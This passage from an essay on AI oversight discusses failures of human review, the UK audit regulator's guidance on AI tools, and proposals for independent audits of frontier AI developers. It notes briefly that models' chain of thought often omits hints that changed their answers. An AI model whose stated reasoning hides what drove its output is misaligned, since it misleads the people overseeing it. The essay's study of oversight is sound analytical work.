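In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examines 41 policies on human oversight and argues that they assume abilities people mostly lack. In experiments, people often can't tell when an algorithm is wrong and override it in the wrong cases. The policies may do harm by making a faulty system seem safe. An agency can adopt the system because a person will check it, and both the agency and the supplier can blame that person when it fails.

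Later evidence supports his doubt. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some recommendations came from a system that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, which suggests that some of the failure came from their priorities rather than an inability to see the problem.

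Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard. The doctors in Pakistan had trained in evaluating AI output critically but did not reliably catch the errors planted in ChatGPT's recommendations. An organisation could train its overseers and record their attendance without knowing how many errors they catch.

There is still a good case for requiring human oversight. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment chose the right category in 45.5 per cent of cases, while a process that adopted every suggestion would have got all of them wrong. Someone also needs the authority to stop a system that starts deleting records, even if that person would be poor at judging its individual verdicts. And a rejected job applicant needs a person who can review the case and change the decision.

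But a reviewer can also make a good system worse. Suppose that 20 of the auditor's 400 verdicts are wrong, and that a reviewer does as well as those radiologists, who chose the right category in 82.3 per cent of cases when the suggestion they saw was right. She would correct 9 of the 20 wrong verdicts but change about 67 of the 380 right ones to wrong. She would probably make fewer such errors with contracts, since a pass-or-fail verdict leaves less room for error than a choice among several categories. Even so, when she disagrees with a verdict, the contract should be checked again before the verdict is changed.

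Green wants agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and that the planned form of oversight works, before they use it. The public should then have a chance to review and approve the plan. A company could adopt the first part by testing its reviewers on planted faults before it treats their approval as a safeguard. Such tests are compatible with Article 14, and they would show whether reviewers catch faults, which a requirement to "remain aware" does not.

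### What regulators found in audit firms

Financial auditors already apply this reasoning to human reviewers. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), which represents American audit firms, explains that a signature alone is little or no evidence that a review works. An auditor must examine what the reviewer investigated and how she reached her conclusions. By that standard, the finance chief's signature on the AI auditor's report would give the board almost no evidence that the report had been properly reviewed.

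Audit firms have been slower to measure the effects of their own AI. In its *Thematic Review* (2025), the FRC, Britain's audit regulator, studied how the country's six largest firms approve automated tools, some of which use AI. All six tested whether tools worked as intended before releasing them, but only two set out the tools' limitations in their approval templates. Accountancy Age's *Big accountancy firms fail to monitor AI’s impact on audit quality* (2025) names the firms as Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC, BDO and Forvis Mazars. None formally measured how the tools affected audit quality, and they monitored the tools mostly to track usage for licensing.

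The FRC published guidance alongside the review, then issued guidance on generative and agentic AI in March 2026. In *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the FRC calls the later guidance the first of its kind from any audit regulator and says it was not issued in response to known failures in quality.

One worked example in the FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) closely resembles the finance chief's case. An audit firm wants to find contracts whose revenue its client may have recorded wrongly. Its tool splits each contract into indexed passages, and a language model extracts those that may indicate risk, such as terms on refunds or contingent payments. The model then evaluates the passages that require judgement, using a separate prompt for each kind of risk. An ordinary calculation turns the results into a score, and human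 auditors test every contract that scores above a threshold.

Nobody at the firm has to check how the tool classifies each contract. The firm's confidence comes from earlier tests on varied contracts, including ambiguous ones meant to show whether the tool would refer them to a person. Staff can see which indicators led the tool to select a contract, and they use those indicators to decide what to test.

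This firm uses AI to choose which contracts people should test, while the finance chief's auditor tells her what she doesn't need to check. If the firm's tool wrongly selects a contract, a person soon finds out, but wrong omissions are still a problem. A model that failed to extract the definition of consequential loss would give the warehouse contract a low score, and no person would test it. The FRC's example relies on staff noticing signs of such failures while they test the selected contracts. The finance chief could add a random check of the rest, which the example does not include.

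In another example, a tool summarises the minutes of board meetings, but the auditor still has to read the minutes. The firm considered a more complex system that might make this unnecessary, but decided it was too uncertain whether current models could be reliable enough.

The FRC gives explanations a smaller role than testing. It suggests showing the model's chain of thought, with references, so that auditors don't misinterpret an output. Auditors can follow the references, but the chain of thought is less dependable as an account of what caused the output. In the hint experiments, models often left out the hint that had changed their answer.

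The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) gives an example of how an explanation can help when it leads to a check. A tool flags unusual accounting entries, and statistical methods identify the features that contributed most to each selection. Some entries are flagged because their amounts are unusual for their descriptions and times. The auditors find that the amounts are correct, which suggests that the problem may lie in similar entries the tool did not flag. They check those and find that the descriptions are wrong but the transactions are genuine. The explanation is approximate, and the FRC accepts explanations that relate inputs to outputs without describing the model's internal workings.

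The 2026 guidance also addresses under-reliance. A firm may accept a higher risk of faulty output from an AI tool if the audit as a whole would still be less likely to miss a misstatement than with the alternative.

In August 2026 the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) proposed revisions to its standard on audit evidence, on which the British standard is based. Its *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework* invites comments until 15 December 2026. The board is also writing four guides on AI tools, which explain existing requirements without adding new ones. According to its *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance*, the guide on overseeing these tools during an audit should appear in April or May 2027.

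### Independent audits of AI developers

An audit firm can test a language model on contracts, but the FRC notes that the firm usually can't examine the data another company used to train the model. The firm therefore depends partly on what the developer discloses. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts verify the safety and security claims of companies developing the most capable AI systems. These experts would have secure access to non-public information such as model internals, training processes and governance records.

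The proposal includes staff interviews as one source among several. It defines four levels of assurance according to how much the auditors take on trust. Auditors rely more on information from the company at the lower levels, and could rule out significant deception by the company at the highest. Brundage and colleagues regard the first level as the best of current practice and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They say the third and fourth are not yet feasible, so no auditor can currently promise a board that there has been no serious deception by a developer.

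They also want auditors to disclose financial ties to developers and to wait before moving between jobs at audit firms and developers. They propose standard terms, which would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor, and a separate body to oversee auditors. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Gujarat's central pool is one model, and the results there suggest that how auditors are paid deserves as much attention as their technical access.

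The evidence for the proposal comes mainly from experience in other industries, because nobody has yet run such a system for AI at full scale. Some of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain from greater demand for audits. This possible conflict of interest is a reason to examine the details closely, but the argument against letting companies check their own work does not depend on who makes it.

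An audit of the developer might confirm that it protects customers' data and tests its models for deception, but it would not show the finance chief whether her system reads the schedules at the back of a contract. Its conclusions could also become outdated within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and to lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply. She could treat her own tests the same way, and run another round of planted faults for each new model, document reader or type of contract before anyone relies on the verdicts.
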